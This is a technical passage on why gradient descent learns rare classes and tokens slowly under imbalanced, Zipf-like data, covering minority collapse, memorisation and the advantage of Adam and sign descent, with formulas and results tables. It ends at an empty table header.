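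Step size is also limited when training large language models. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 130 million weights using minibatch gradient descent with momentum. The best step size was 0.5, and training diverged above it. They attribute the limit to very uneven gradients across tokens in the output layer and to sudden spikes in the gradients of whole layers. The uneven gradients fit the weighted quadratic, but the quadratic doesn't include the spikes.

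Glentis and colleagues capped the size of the gradients, which is called clipping, and could then use step sizes of 100 to 300. On a model with 7 billion weights, this cut the gap in validation loss between gradient descent and Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, from over 50% to about 2.3%. The small step size was evidently a large part of the problem. But clipping also changes the relative size of the updates, so this is no longer plain gradient descent. The average loss also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rare tokens.

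### Loss over time for a softmax classifier

The error in the weighted quadratic shrinks by a constant factor per step. Cross-entropy is slower, because the pull also contains $1-p_c$ and fades as the network fits the class. Kunstner and colleagues prove a rate for a stripped-down case with these assumptions:

- All examples of a class are identical, and the inputs of different classes are orthogonal (their inner product is zero).
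- The classifier is a single layer without biases, and all its weights start at zero.
- The steps are infinitely small. Time $t$ then stands for the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and researchers call this limit gradient flow.

Under these assumptions, the classes don't affect each other. Let $m$ be the difference between the correct logit and any of the others, which all stay equal. With $C$ classes, the loss on class $k$ is $\ell_k = \log(1+(C-1)e^{-m})$. Once this is small, it is close to both $(C-1)e^{-m}$ and $1-p_k$. The margin $m$ grows at a rate of about $\pi_k(1-p_k)$, so

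$$\frac{d\ell_k}{dt} \approx -\ell_k\,\frac{dm}{dt} \approx -\pi_k\,\ell_k^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ell_k(t) \approx \frac{1}{\pi_k\,t}$$

Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss is of this order once $\pi_k t$ exceeds roughly $1+\log C$, which is about 12 for 50,000 classes. A class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach any given loss.

The result applies only to small steps. With orthogonal inputs, one very large step would solve the problem, but on realistic data, where the classes overlap, such a step would make training unstable. The rate also implies that gradient descent eventually fits every class. On a small linear problem, Kunstner and colleagues found that the loss on the rarest classes dropped below its starting value only after 1,000 steps, but by 10,000 steps the loss was falling for all classes.

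### Frequency also enters the curvature

The largest stable step depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the weighted quadratic, the curvature for class $k$ is $\pi_k$. A softmax classifier, however, starts with the same curvature for every class, although the gradients already differ. On one example with features $h$, the curvature for $w_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)\,hh^\top$, which depends on the predicted probability but not on the label, and all predicted probabilities start at $1/C$.

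The curvature comes to depend on frequency once the network starts assigning examples correctly. Kunstner and colleagues assume that it gives class $k$ a substantial probability $p$ on the class's own examples and a probability of order $1/C$ on all others. Then only the class's own examples contribute much, and

$$\text{gradient} \approx (1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar h_k, \qquad \text{curvature} \approx p(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar H_k$$

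where $\bar h_k$ and $\bar H_k$ are the means of $h$ and $hh^\top$ over the class. Both now contain the factor $\pi_k$. If two classes have similar features and similar $p$, and one is a thousand times rarer, its loss surface is a thousand times flatter. It could take steps a thousand times larger, but the frequent class prevents this.

The derivation requires $\pi_k$ to be much larger than $1/C$. Kunstner and colleagues show that, under Zipf's law, the classes that meet this condition make up nearly all the data as the number of classes goes to infinity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cutoff in their proof covers only the top 430 or so, about 58% of the text. They measured the predicted pattern in a linear model with 4,095 classes, but under gradient descent it appeared only for frequent classes, because the rare ones had hardly been learned. The pattern develops during training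 and is not a fixed property of the loss. When they reversed the sign of all the weights, they found the opposite correlation.

### Why the loss on rare classes can rise first

In the simple gradient-flow case, the loss on every class falls from the start. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this changes when each class has a bias. When the model gives all classes equal probability, gradient descent lowers the biases of classes that are rarer than average, and the loss on those classes rises. In their GPT-2 run, the loss on the rarest tokens barely changed and was still above its starting value.

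Part of this rise comes from the network learning the class frequencies, as in the Zipf example. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks whose outputs first approach the class frequencies, the best prediction possible without using the input. When the classes are imbalanced, this stage strongly biases the network towards the majority class.

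Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derive when a step harms the minority. Let $g_0$ be the minority's contribution to the gradient and $g_1$ the majority's. A small step along $-(g_0+g_1)$ changes the minority loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_0\cdot(g_0+g_1) = -\eta\,\|g_0\|^2\,(1 + R\cos\alpha)$$

where $R = \|g_1\|/\|g_0\|$ and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The minority loss falls only if $1 + R\cos\alpha$ is positive. With equally long gradients, that is true for any angle below 180 degrees. If the majority gradient is 60 times longer, the angle must be below 91 degrees. An untrained network is likely to violate this condition, because it computes similar features for all inputs, and raising the majority logit on majority examples then raises it on minority examples too.

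Francazi and colleagues trained a network on two classes with a 60:1 ratio, using the full dataset at each step. Within the first epoch (one pass through the data), recall rose to 100% on the majority class and fell to zero on the minority class. They call this the minority initial drop. It disappeared when they rescaled the two classes' gradients to equal length, which is good evidence that the difference in length caused it. Rescaling was not enough with small minibatches, because they contain few minority examples and the direction of the minority gradient is therefore noisy.

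*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern on a range of imbalanced datasets. Minority-class loss mostly rose in the early epochs, and minority-class recall on the training data fell to zero before recovering. On a few datasets, the imbalance had little effect.

### How long the majority dominates

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that if the minority contributes little enough to the gradient and curvature, a gradient step lowers the majority loss everywhere in weight space except in small regions around that loss's stationary points. These regions shrink as the skew grows. Training therefore nearly always begins by improving on the majority, and the minority can improve at the majority's expense only near a solution that fits the majority alone. Before then, both losses can fall together.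 The theorem assumes that the majority loss curves in every direction near its stationary points, which they justify partly by the use of weight decay. Lezane and colleagues extend the analysis to other optimizers and bound how long the initial phase of improving on the majority lasts.

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay by removing images from one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. When they kept only 1% of that class, an 18-layer network's training accuracy on it stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. They also compared how long the reduced class and the whole training set took to reach 90% accuracy. The table gives the extra time for the reduced class as a percentage of the time for the whole set.

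| Network | Weights | 1% of images kept | 10% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% |

The delay depends much less on frequency than the weighted quadratic would suggest. When the class becomes 30 times rarer, going from 30% to 1%, ResNet18's total time for this class, relative to the whole set, rises only from 2.1 to 3.9. One reason may be that accuracy requires only that the correct logit be the highest, while the quadratic measures distance to the best weights. A deep network can also reuse features it learned from the other nine classes.

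Training the features along with the output weights can make the delay in learning rare classes depend less on their frequency. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a model with squared-error loss in which every example has its own freely trainable features. The features and output weights start small, and each grows faster as the other gets larger. The model first learns to tell the frequent classes apart, then frequent from rare, and finally the rare classes from each other. The time to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix, which measures how strongly the labels express that distinction. The delay for rare classes therefore grows with the square root of the imbalance ratio rather than with the ratio itself.

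For two classes of 100 images and two of 10, the model predicts that the times to learn the three distinctions among them are in the proportions 1 to 1.3 to 3.2. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small image network on handwritten digits with these class sizes, and it learned the distinctions by steps 40, 150 and 183, which matches the predicted order but not the proportions. They used cross-entropy and Adam, so a network can learn rare classes last even without plain gradient descent.

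### Modified MNIST

The slow progress on rare classes could come from random sampling, since many minibatches contain no examples of a given rare class, or from some peculiarity of language. Kunstner and colleagues tested both possibilities with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 51,200 copies of these images with a small barcode in one corner. The barcode encodes one of 1,024 numbers, and each combination of digit and barcode is a new class. This gives 10,240 rare classes with five images each, which together make up about half the data.

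They trained a small convolutional network, a common design for images, and computed every gradient on the full dataset, so there was no sampling noise. Gradient descent reduced the loss on the ten frequent classes but made almost no progress on the rare half. So the problem can occur without text or random minibatches.

Gradient descent stalled only when it trained the network on the barcoded images and the original digits together. To check whether the barcodes were simply hard to read, Kunstner and colleagues also trained the network on the barcoded images alone, where every class has five images. Gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps. It also drove the loss to zero on the original digits alone.

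A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with photographs, which used two subsets of ImageNet with about 10,000 pictures each. One subset had equal class sizes, and the other had class sizes that followed Zipf's law. An 18-layer network trained with minibatch gradient descent learned the equally sized classes about as well as one trained with Adam, but it fell behind on the rare classes of the skewed subset.

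### When imbalance does no harm

Skewed class frequencies alone are not enough to make gradient descent learn rare classes slowly. Kunstner and colleagues built a dataset with heavy-tailed class frequencies on which gradient descent fits rare and frequent classes equally fast. The inputs are random vectors with mean zero and more dimensions than there are examples, so any two are nearly orthogonal. When they shifted the mean from zero to one, which gave all inputs a common component, gradient descent fit the rare classes more slowly than the frequent ones.

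The reason is that frequent classes learn fast only because their examples help each other. Suppose every input has length one and any two inputs of the same class have an inner product of $s$. In a one-layer classifier, a step on one example raises the correct logit of another in proportion to $s$. If a class has $n_c$ of the $N$ examples, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the class's own examples raise each correct logit by

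$$\frac{\eta\,(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (n_c-1)\,s\big)$$

With $s = 0$, the bracket equals 1 for every class, and the network learns each example separately, at a speed that doesn't depend on class size. With even a slight similarity of $s = 0.01$, the bracket is 51 for a class of 5,000 examples and 1.04 for a class of five, so the network learns the frequent class 49 times faster.

Real data are more like the second case. A bias acts like an extra input that is always one, so all inputs have something in common. Kunstner and colleagues cite evidence that a transformer's representations of different tokens become more alike with depth. They also saw the usual lag on rare tokens when they trained only the last layer of a small transformer. If inputs were perfectly orthogonal, a one-layer classifier could only memorise, because nothing it learned from one example would carry over to another.

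## Why rare classes still do worse once the training data are fitted

Gradient descent eventually fits rare classes, but a network that classifies every training image correctly can still fail on new images of those classes. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) trained 18-layer networks on three sets of small images: photographs (CIFAR-10), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Each set has ten classes, and they made five large and five small while keeping the total at 25,250 images. Every network reached practically perfect training accuracy by epoch 120, and training continued to epoch 350. The table shows recall, in per cent, on a balanced test set.

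| Imbalance ratio | Images per small class | Photographs, large classes | Photographs, small classes | Clothing, small classes | Digits, small classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 99.3 |
| 5 | 842 | 88.7 | 58.9 | 85.2 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 459 | 89.4 | 41.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 71.4 | 93.8 |

At a ratio of 100, recall on the small photograph classes is 1.9%, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the network evidently assigns nearly all of these photographs to the large classes. With the same 50 images per class, it recognises 93.8% of new digits, presumably because digits vary much less than photographs.

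### Head classes get longer weight vectors

Part of the problem lies in the output layer. The logit of class $c$ can be written as

$$z_c = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_c + b_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the class's weight vector $w_c$ and the features $h$. Kang and colleagues found in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) that the length $\|w_c\|$ tends to grow with the number of training images in the class. The lengths became more similar when they trained the output layer further on class-balanced samples. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) compares these lengths across several correction methods on a skewed version of CIFAR-10 and concludes that the methods work partly by evening them out.

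The network assigns more of the ambiguous inputs to a class with a longer weight vector. Suppose two classes' weight vectors are at right angles, the biases are zero, and a picture's features lie between the two vectors. If the vectors are equally long, the decision boundary is 45 degrees from each. If the head class's vector is 2.4 times as long, the boundary is only 23 degrees from the tail class's vector, and the network assigns pictures with features on the other side of it to the head class.

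Kang and colleagues also proposed τ-normalisation, a correction that needs no further training. It divides each weight vector by its length raised to a power τ, so τ = 0 changes nothing and τ = 1 makes all lengths equal. When Zhu and colleagues applied it on ImageNet-LT, test recall on tail classes rose from 8.8% to 31.4%, and recall on head classes fell from 66.0% to 60.2%. On Places-LT, tail recall rose from 3.5% to 21.5%. The correction changes only the lengths of the weight vectors, so the uncorrected networks already had features that could identify many of the tail pictures they got wrong. But even with the correction, tail recall on ImageNet-LT is only about half of head recall.

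A network should favor common classes to some extent when the test data have the same class frequencies as the training data. If a picture fits two classes equally well and one of them is 100 times more common, the right probability for the common class is about 99%. On a balanced test set, the same preference lowers recall for the rare class. A network could therefore learn the training distribution perfectly and still do worse on rare classes in a balanced test.

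### When the weights of rare classes merge

Under a strong enough skew, the weight vectors of rare classes can become identical. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted this from a simplified network and then found it in real ones. Their model keeps only the output layer. It replaces everything below with freely adjustable features, one vector $h_{k,i}$ for each training image $i$ of class $k$, and limits the average squared lengths:

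$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(Wh_{k,i},\,k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\le E_W,\quad \frac1K\sum_k\frac1{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2\le E_H$$

The two limits stand in for weight decay. Without them, the network could keep lowering the loss by making its logits ever larger.

With balanced classes, the best solution is symmetric. All images of a class have the same features, each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its features, and the angle between any two classes is the same and as large as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 96 degrees for ten classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho had earlier observed this pattern in real networks trained past zero training error and named it neural collapse.

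Fang and colleagues then solved the model for two groups of classes, one large and one small. As the imbalance ratio grew, the angle between the weight vectors of small classes shrank and reached zero at a finite ratio, which they call minority collapse. Above that ratio, the network gives all small classes the same probability on every input, so it cannot tell them apart even on its training images. Their proof covers only the case where the ratio goes to infinity. They found the finite threshold numerically, and it is lower when the limits on the lengths are tighter.

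Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact threshold for a version with penalties in place of limits. Let $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ be the penalties on the weights and features, $n_B$ the number of images in each small class and $N$ the total number of images. The small classes merge when

$$\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{N}$$

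The left side is how much the penalty would rise if the network began to separate the small classes, and the right side is how much the average loss would fall. Adding images to the large classes increases $N$ and so makes the fall in loss smaller, even though the small classes have not changed. For five large and five small classes, with 100 images per small class and a left side of 0.005, the threshold is $N = 2{,}000$, or 300 images per large class. Hong and Ling trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and the small classes merged at about that point.

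A penalty of 0.005 is heavy. In other experiments, Hong and Ling used penalties that make the left side about 0.00003. With 50 images per small class, the formula gives a threshold ratio of roughly 890. Fang and colleagues' networks also collapsed only at extreme ratios under ordinary weight decay. With seven large classes in CIFAR-10, the small classes' weights in an 18-layer network merged completely only at a ratio of 5,000, which left one image in each small class. Full minority collapse is therefore unlikely to explain most failures on the usual benchmarks, and it can't explain the 1.9% above, because that network had classified all its training images correctly.

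### Uneven geometry without merging

Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze the model with free features as the penalty approaches zero. The network then fits every training image, no weights merge at any finite ratio, and all classes have the same margin between the correct logit and the others. The training gap is zero, but the weights and features that produce these equal margins are uneven.

The reason for the unequal lengths is easiest to see for one class in isolation. Suppose its weight vector has length $a$, its $n$ training images all have features of length $b$ in the same direction, and the logit must reach $ab = m$. The penalty is proportional to $a^2 + nb^2$, because it counts the weight vector once and the features $n$ times. The cheapest solution is

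$$a^2 = m\sqrt n,\qquad b^2 = \frac{m}{\sqrt n}$$

A class with many images therefore gets a long weight vector and short features, and a class with few images gets a short weight vector and long features. With 100 times as many images, the weight vector is 3.2 times as long. The full solution also requires the classes to be distinguishable, which reduces the ratio to 2.4 for ten classes. The following values for five large and five small classes come from Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formulas.

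| Imbalance ratio | Weight length, large ÷ small | Feature length, small ÷ large | Angle between two large classes' weights | Angle between two small classes' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 96° | 96° |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 98° | 88° |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 99° | 70° |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 99° | 48° |

The angle between small classes reaches zero only as the ratio goes to infinity, so minority collapse is the limiting case of this geometry.

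On the training images, the longer features of small classes make up for their shorter weight vectors. A new image may not get equally long features, and then the large classes have the advantage. This explanation of test errors is plausible but unproven, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about generalisation. In their real networks, the weight vectors moved towards the predicted geometry during training. The features matched it less well, especially those of the small classes at a ratio of 100. Real features come from shared layers, so a network can't adjust them separately for each image, as it could in the theoretical model.

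### Five images say little about the sixth

Even if a network fits the training images of every class with equal margins, those margins are a much less reliable sign of accuracy on new images when a class has only five training examples. The network can classify five images correctly by relying on details, such as a branch in the background, that new images of the class may lack.

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that relying on such details can still be the best strategy available. He counts a training example as memorised if the network gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. For example $i$ in a training set $S$, the degree of memorisation is

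$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[f_S(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr\big[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $f_S$ is a network trained on the whole set, $f_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training.

In this argument, the data are a mixture of many kinds of example, most of them rare. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 10,000 pictures, and the training set has 10,000 pictures. About 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together they supply 3.7% of new pictures. If a memorised picture is enough to recognise others of its kind, a network that does not memorise single examples loses those 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose instead that the same 10% of the data comes from a million kinds, each a thousand times rarer. Nearly 1,000 training pictures will be the only one of their kind, but those kinds supply just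 0.01% of new pictures, so memorising them is almost useless. A network cannot determine from a single picture which case applies. When frequencies have a long tail, a learner has to memorise single examples to be near-optimal, because enough of them belong to kinds that will come up again.

These kinds can be subgroups within a class. A frequent class can contain rare kinds, such as sparrows photographed from below, and in a class with five pictures, each may be the only one of its kind.

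Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on image datasets. They trained many networks on random subsets of the training images and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. Some memorised images made the networks more accurate on particular test images, often very similar ones from the same class. Removing memorised images from training also lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that removal had the same effect on language tasks. It used influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining the network.

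Memorisation helps only if the example is a good one. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that networks memorise mislabelled images as readily as useful rare ones, and a high value of mem alone doesn't distinguish them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that theories of this kind rest on special settings, and it's unclear how well they carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help because a network can combine features it has memorised from different rare examples. A large drop from training to test recall on tail classes does not show that memorisation caused the drop, and suppressing memorisation might lower test recall further.

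Fang and colleagues separated scarcity from competition by keeping five or six images in each small class and enlarging only the large classes. Test accuracy on the small classes was lower when the large classes were 1,000 times their size than when all classes were the same size, even though the small classes had equally few images in both cases. On Fashion-MNIST, with six images in each of five small classes and 1,000 times as many in each large class, an 11-layer network had a recall of 20% on the small classes. Repeating the six images many times during training raised this to 57%. So the six images contained enough information for at least 57% recall, and competition from the large classes had kept the network from using much of it. The 57% is slightly inflated because Fang and colleagues picked the best of four repetition rates by test accuracy. The remaining errors could come from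 scarcity, which repeating the same images cannot fix.

### Probabilities that are too low for tail classes

Zhu and colleagues' networks also give tail classes a mean probability below the class frequency on the training images, and the gap grows with the imbalance ratio. The figures below are averages over the tail classes.

| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 29% |
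| 50 | 16% | 59% |
| 100 | 20% | 72% |

The shortfall depends on more than the ratio. At a ratio of 100, it is 20% in CIFAR-10-LT, where the smallest class has 50 images, and 72% in CIFAR-100-LT, where the smallest class has five. When the ratio in CIFAR-100-LT is 10, its smallest class also has 50 images, and the shortfall is 29%, fairly close to that in CIFAR-10-LT.

Such a large shortfall means that the network has not fitted these classes. The total probability that a class receives includes what it receives on its own images, so

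$$\frac{\bar p_c}{f_c} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{\text{all } i} p_c(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} p_c(x_i)$$

If the left side averages 0.28, the mean probability of the correct class on tail images is at most 28%. This differs from the state of the networks that Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained to zero error. Zhu and colleagues used a smaller kind of network and randomly cropped and flipped the images, which makes the images harder to memorise.

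On ImageNet-LT, the network misclassifies most of its tail training images, yet the shortfall is only 13%, so it must assign a good part of its tail-class probability on images of other classes.

Weight decay seems an obvious suspect, but it is not a very good explanation. A penalty on the weight vectors alone leaves the gradient for the biases unchanged, so mean probability and frequency must still match wherever that gradient is zero. If the penalty also covers the biases, with strength $\lambda$, the condition becomes

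$$\bar p_c = f_c - \lambda b_c$$

A rare class would normally have a negative bias, so weight decay on the bias would raise the class's mean probability above its frequency. With Zhu and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.0005$, a bias of −1 would roughly double the mean probability of a class with five of the 10,847 images. Weight decay on the bias could explain a mean probability below the class's frequency only if tail classes had positive biases.

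Incomplete fitting is more plausible. For a class with five images, a shortfall of 72% produces a gradient of only 0.00033 on the bias, and closing the shortfall would require the bias to rise by at least 1.3. At the initial step size, with momentum, that would take 45 epochs or more if only the bias changed. Zhu and colleagues cut the step size tenfold at epoch 160 and again at epoch 180, and stopped at epoch 200. A shortfall that arose after the first cut would not have had time to close. The random crops could also contribute if the networks were measured on different versions of the images from those used in training.

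### What more training can change

More training at a sufficient step size should remove most of the shortfall in total probability, and it can raise recall on tail images that the network has not yet fitted. It does not make the weight vectors equally long. Thrampoulidis and colleagues kept training for about 230 epochs after their networks had fitted the data, and the weights kept moving towards the uneven geometry. Training longer with the same penalty does not separate merged weights either, because merged weights minimise the penalised loss and further training brings the network closer to that minimum.

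Separating merged weights requires a weaker penalty, more images of the rare classes or a different loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that averaging the loss within each class and then over classes restores the symmetric geometry, whatever the class sizes. Their proof again treats the features as free variables, and it assumes equal lengths by fixing every weight and feature vector at length one. It also covers only the training images, so a class with five images gets an equal share of the feature space but no new information about what its members look like.

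That information has to come from more pictures of the class or from features learned on other data. Enlarging all classes in proportion also makes the geometry more symmetric, but slowly. Hong and Ling prove that the solution approaches the symmetric one if the ratio between class sizes stays fixed and the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Their bound on the remaining asymmetry falls only as $1/\log N$, so going from 10,000 images to 100 million would halve the bound.

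## How Adam and sign descent speed up rare classes

Gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, even though the gradients for rare classes can be thousands of times smaller than those for frequent ones. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, in effect gives each weight its own step size. With large minibatches, it learns rare tokens much sooner than gradient descent does.

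### From Adam to the sign of the gradient

For every weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. Each step updates both averages and then the weight:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, commonly 0.9 and 0.95, set how slowly old gradients fade. Implementations also add a tiny number to $\sqrt v$ to avoid dividing by zero, and correct both averages for starting at zero.

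If the gradient stays the same from step to step, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt v$ equals $|g|$. The weight then moves by exactly $\eta$, whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.0001. Kunstner reduces Adam to sign descent in this way, since $g/\sqrt{g^2}$ is just the sign of $g$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(g)$$

Adam and sign descent differ when the gradient fluctuates. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, sign descent takes a full step each time, while Adam hardly moves because $m$, its running average of the gradient, stays near zero. Theorists often study sign descent instead because Adam is much harder to analyse, as *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) notes.

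In the weighted quadratic, where class $k$ has a gradient of $\pi_k w_k$, dividing by the gradient's size cancels the frequency:

$$\frac{\pi_k w_k}{|\pi_k w_k|} = \text{sign}(w_k)$$

If every error starts at 1 and the step size is 0.01, sign descent brings the errors of all classes to zero in 100 steps. Gradient descent needs about 230,000 steps to reduce the error of class 50,000 to 1%. But sign descent reaches exactly zero only if the initial error is a multiple of the step size. Otherwise it keeps jumping back and forth across the solution, and only a smaller step size can reduce the error further.

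Adam's division also compensates for some of the differences in curvature. Once a network assigns examples to the right classes, both the gradient and the curvature scale with class frequency, so dividing by the size of the gradient has roughly the same effect as dividing by the curvature. Kunstner and colleagues point out that gradient size is not a good substitute for curvature in general. It works here because differences in frequency dominate both. In their linear model with 4,095 classes, Adam fitted the rarest classes faster than the frequent ones. The labels in that dataset were random, so the model could only memorise them, and a class with two examples is presumably easier to memorise than one with two thousand.

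### A rate that does not depend on frequency

Kunstner and colleagues prove that sign descent is equally fast on all classes in the same stripped-down case in which the loss under gradient flow is about $1/(\pi_k t)$. Under sign descent, the correct logit rises at speed 1 and all others fall at speed 1, however rare the class. The margin is therefore $2t$, and with $C$ classes the loss is

$$\ell_k(t) = \log\!\big(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-2t}\big)$$

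With 50,000 classes, every class reaches a loss of 0.01 at $t \approx 7.7$ under sign descent. Under gradient flow, with class frequencies following Zipf's law, the most frequent class reaches it at about $t = 1{,}300$ and the rarest at about 65 million. These times aren't directly comparable between methods because the step sizes differ, but classes can be compared within each method. The rarest class takes 50,000 times as long as the most frequent under gradient flow, while both take the same time under sign descent.

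Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this case favours sign descent. Each weight receives gradients from only one class's examples, so gradients from different classes never conflict, and infinitely small steps cannot overshoot.

Yadav and colleagues prove a result for steps of ordinary size. In their model, which only has to learn the token frequencies, the excess loss after $T$ steps of sign descent is at most

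$$\frac{(\log d)^2 \log T}{4T}$$

for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens and a suitable step size. Starting from equal logits, no logit has to move further than about $\tfrac12\log d$, which is 5.4 for 50,000 tokens, and sign descent moves all of them at once. The number of steps thus grows only with the square of $\log d$, apart from smaller factors, whereas for gradient descent it grows almost in proportion to $d$.

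There is no such proof for Adam, although it also did much better than gradient descent when Yadav and colleagues ran it on this model. The theory they tried gives no better bound for Adam than for gradient descent. It predicts an advantage for Adam on the weighted quadratic, where the classes don't affect each other, but this predicted advantage disappears when the model has a softmax.

### GPT-2 and skewed ImageNet

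Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Adam and with gradient descent, using a constant step size chosen by search for each. Adam lowered the loss on all ten token frequency groups, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rarest tokens.

Adam also reduced the validation loss on rare tokens faster, so its advantage in this run was not just memorisation of the training text. Kunstner and colleagues did not find this validation improvement in all their experiments, some of which used very small datasets, and they warn that fitting rare classes better in training can lead to overfitting.

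Language models differ from image classifiers in many ways besides token frequencies, so an ImageNet experiment is a useful check on the role of frequency. Kunstner and colleagues trained ResNet18 on two subsets with different class sizes. The skewed subset had $1300/k$ pictures of the $k$-th class, rounded up, from 1,300 for the largest class to two for the smallest. The other had ten pictures per class. Gradient descent fell behind Adam only on the skewed subset, where Adam made progress on all frequency groups.

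They repeated the comparison with two other networks. A ResNet18 with a different kind of normalisation layer trained slightly better with Adam than with gradient descent even when the classes were equal in size, and the skew widened the difference. With a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, the skew slowed gradient descent but had no visible effect on Adam. Adam also learned both halves of the barcoded MNIST data, whereas gradient descent had stalled on the rare half.

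In each of these image comparisons, the network stayed the same and the class sizes changed, so the skew very probably caused the slowdown. However, the results are for training loss, and many classes had only two pictures, so the results give little evidence of how well the network would recognise new pictures.

### The direction of the update matters most

Adam differs from plain gradient descent in three ways: it has momentum, it changes the overall length of the update, and it changes the update's direction. Kunstner and colleagues separated these effects by comparing four optimizers, with and without momentum:

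- Gradient descent.
- Normalised gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length. This changes the length of the update but not its direction.
- Sign descent, which also changes the direction.
- Adam.

They trained only the last layer of a small transformer, with everything below it frozen at its random starting values, and used the full dataset for every step. Momentum and normalisation both helped, but taking the sign helped more than either on rare tokens. Sign descent performed about as well as Adam. They saw a similar pattern when they trained the whole transformer, a linear model, and the convolutional network for barcoded MNIST.

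Normalisation isn't enough because it divides every entry of the gradient by the same number. If one class's gradient is a thousand times smaller than another's, its update is still a thousand times smaller.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, reached a similar conclusion in a larger language model. They used grafting, which combines the direction of one optimizer's update with the size of another's. With large minibatches, combining Adam's direction and gradient descent's size worked about as well as Adam, while combining gradient descent's direction and Adam's size worked about as badly as gradient descent.

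They also tried capping the largest 10% of the entries in gradient descent's update, which narrowed the gap with Adam but did not close it. The capped entries came from every layer, most often from normalisation layers, which have no separate weights for each token. Badly scaled gradients therefore also occur in parts of the network that token frequency does not affect directly.

### Scaling with vocabulary size

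Kunstner and Bach work out how the number of steps grows with vocabulary size in a linear bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The model is a table with $d \times d$ entries. Row $i$ should contain the probability of each token $j$ after token $i$, and every entry starts at zero. If $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error in an entry, the squared-error loss above its minimum is

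$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\pi_i\sum_{j=1}^{d}e_{ij}^2$$

The gradient for an entry is $\pi_i e_{ij}$, so gradient descent learns each row at a speed proportional to the frequency of the current token. It is therefore slow to learn what follows a rare token, not when to predict one. Sign descent moves the entries in every row equally fast.

Kunstner and Bach assume that token frequencies are proportional to $1/k^\alpha$, and that the sorted probabilities within each row follow the same law. The table shows, up to constant factors, how the number of steps grows if training must reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value.

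| Frequencies | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
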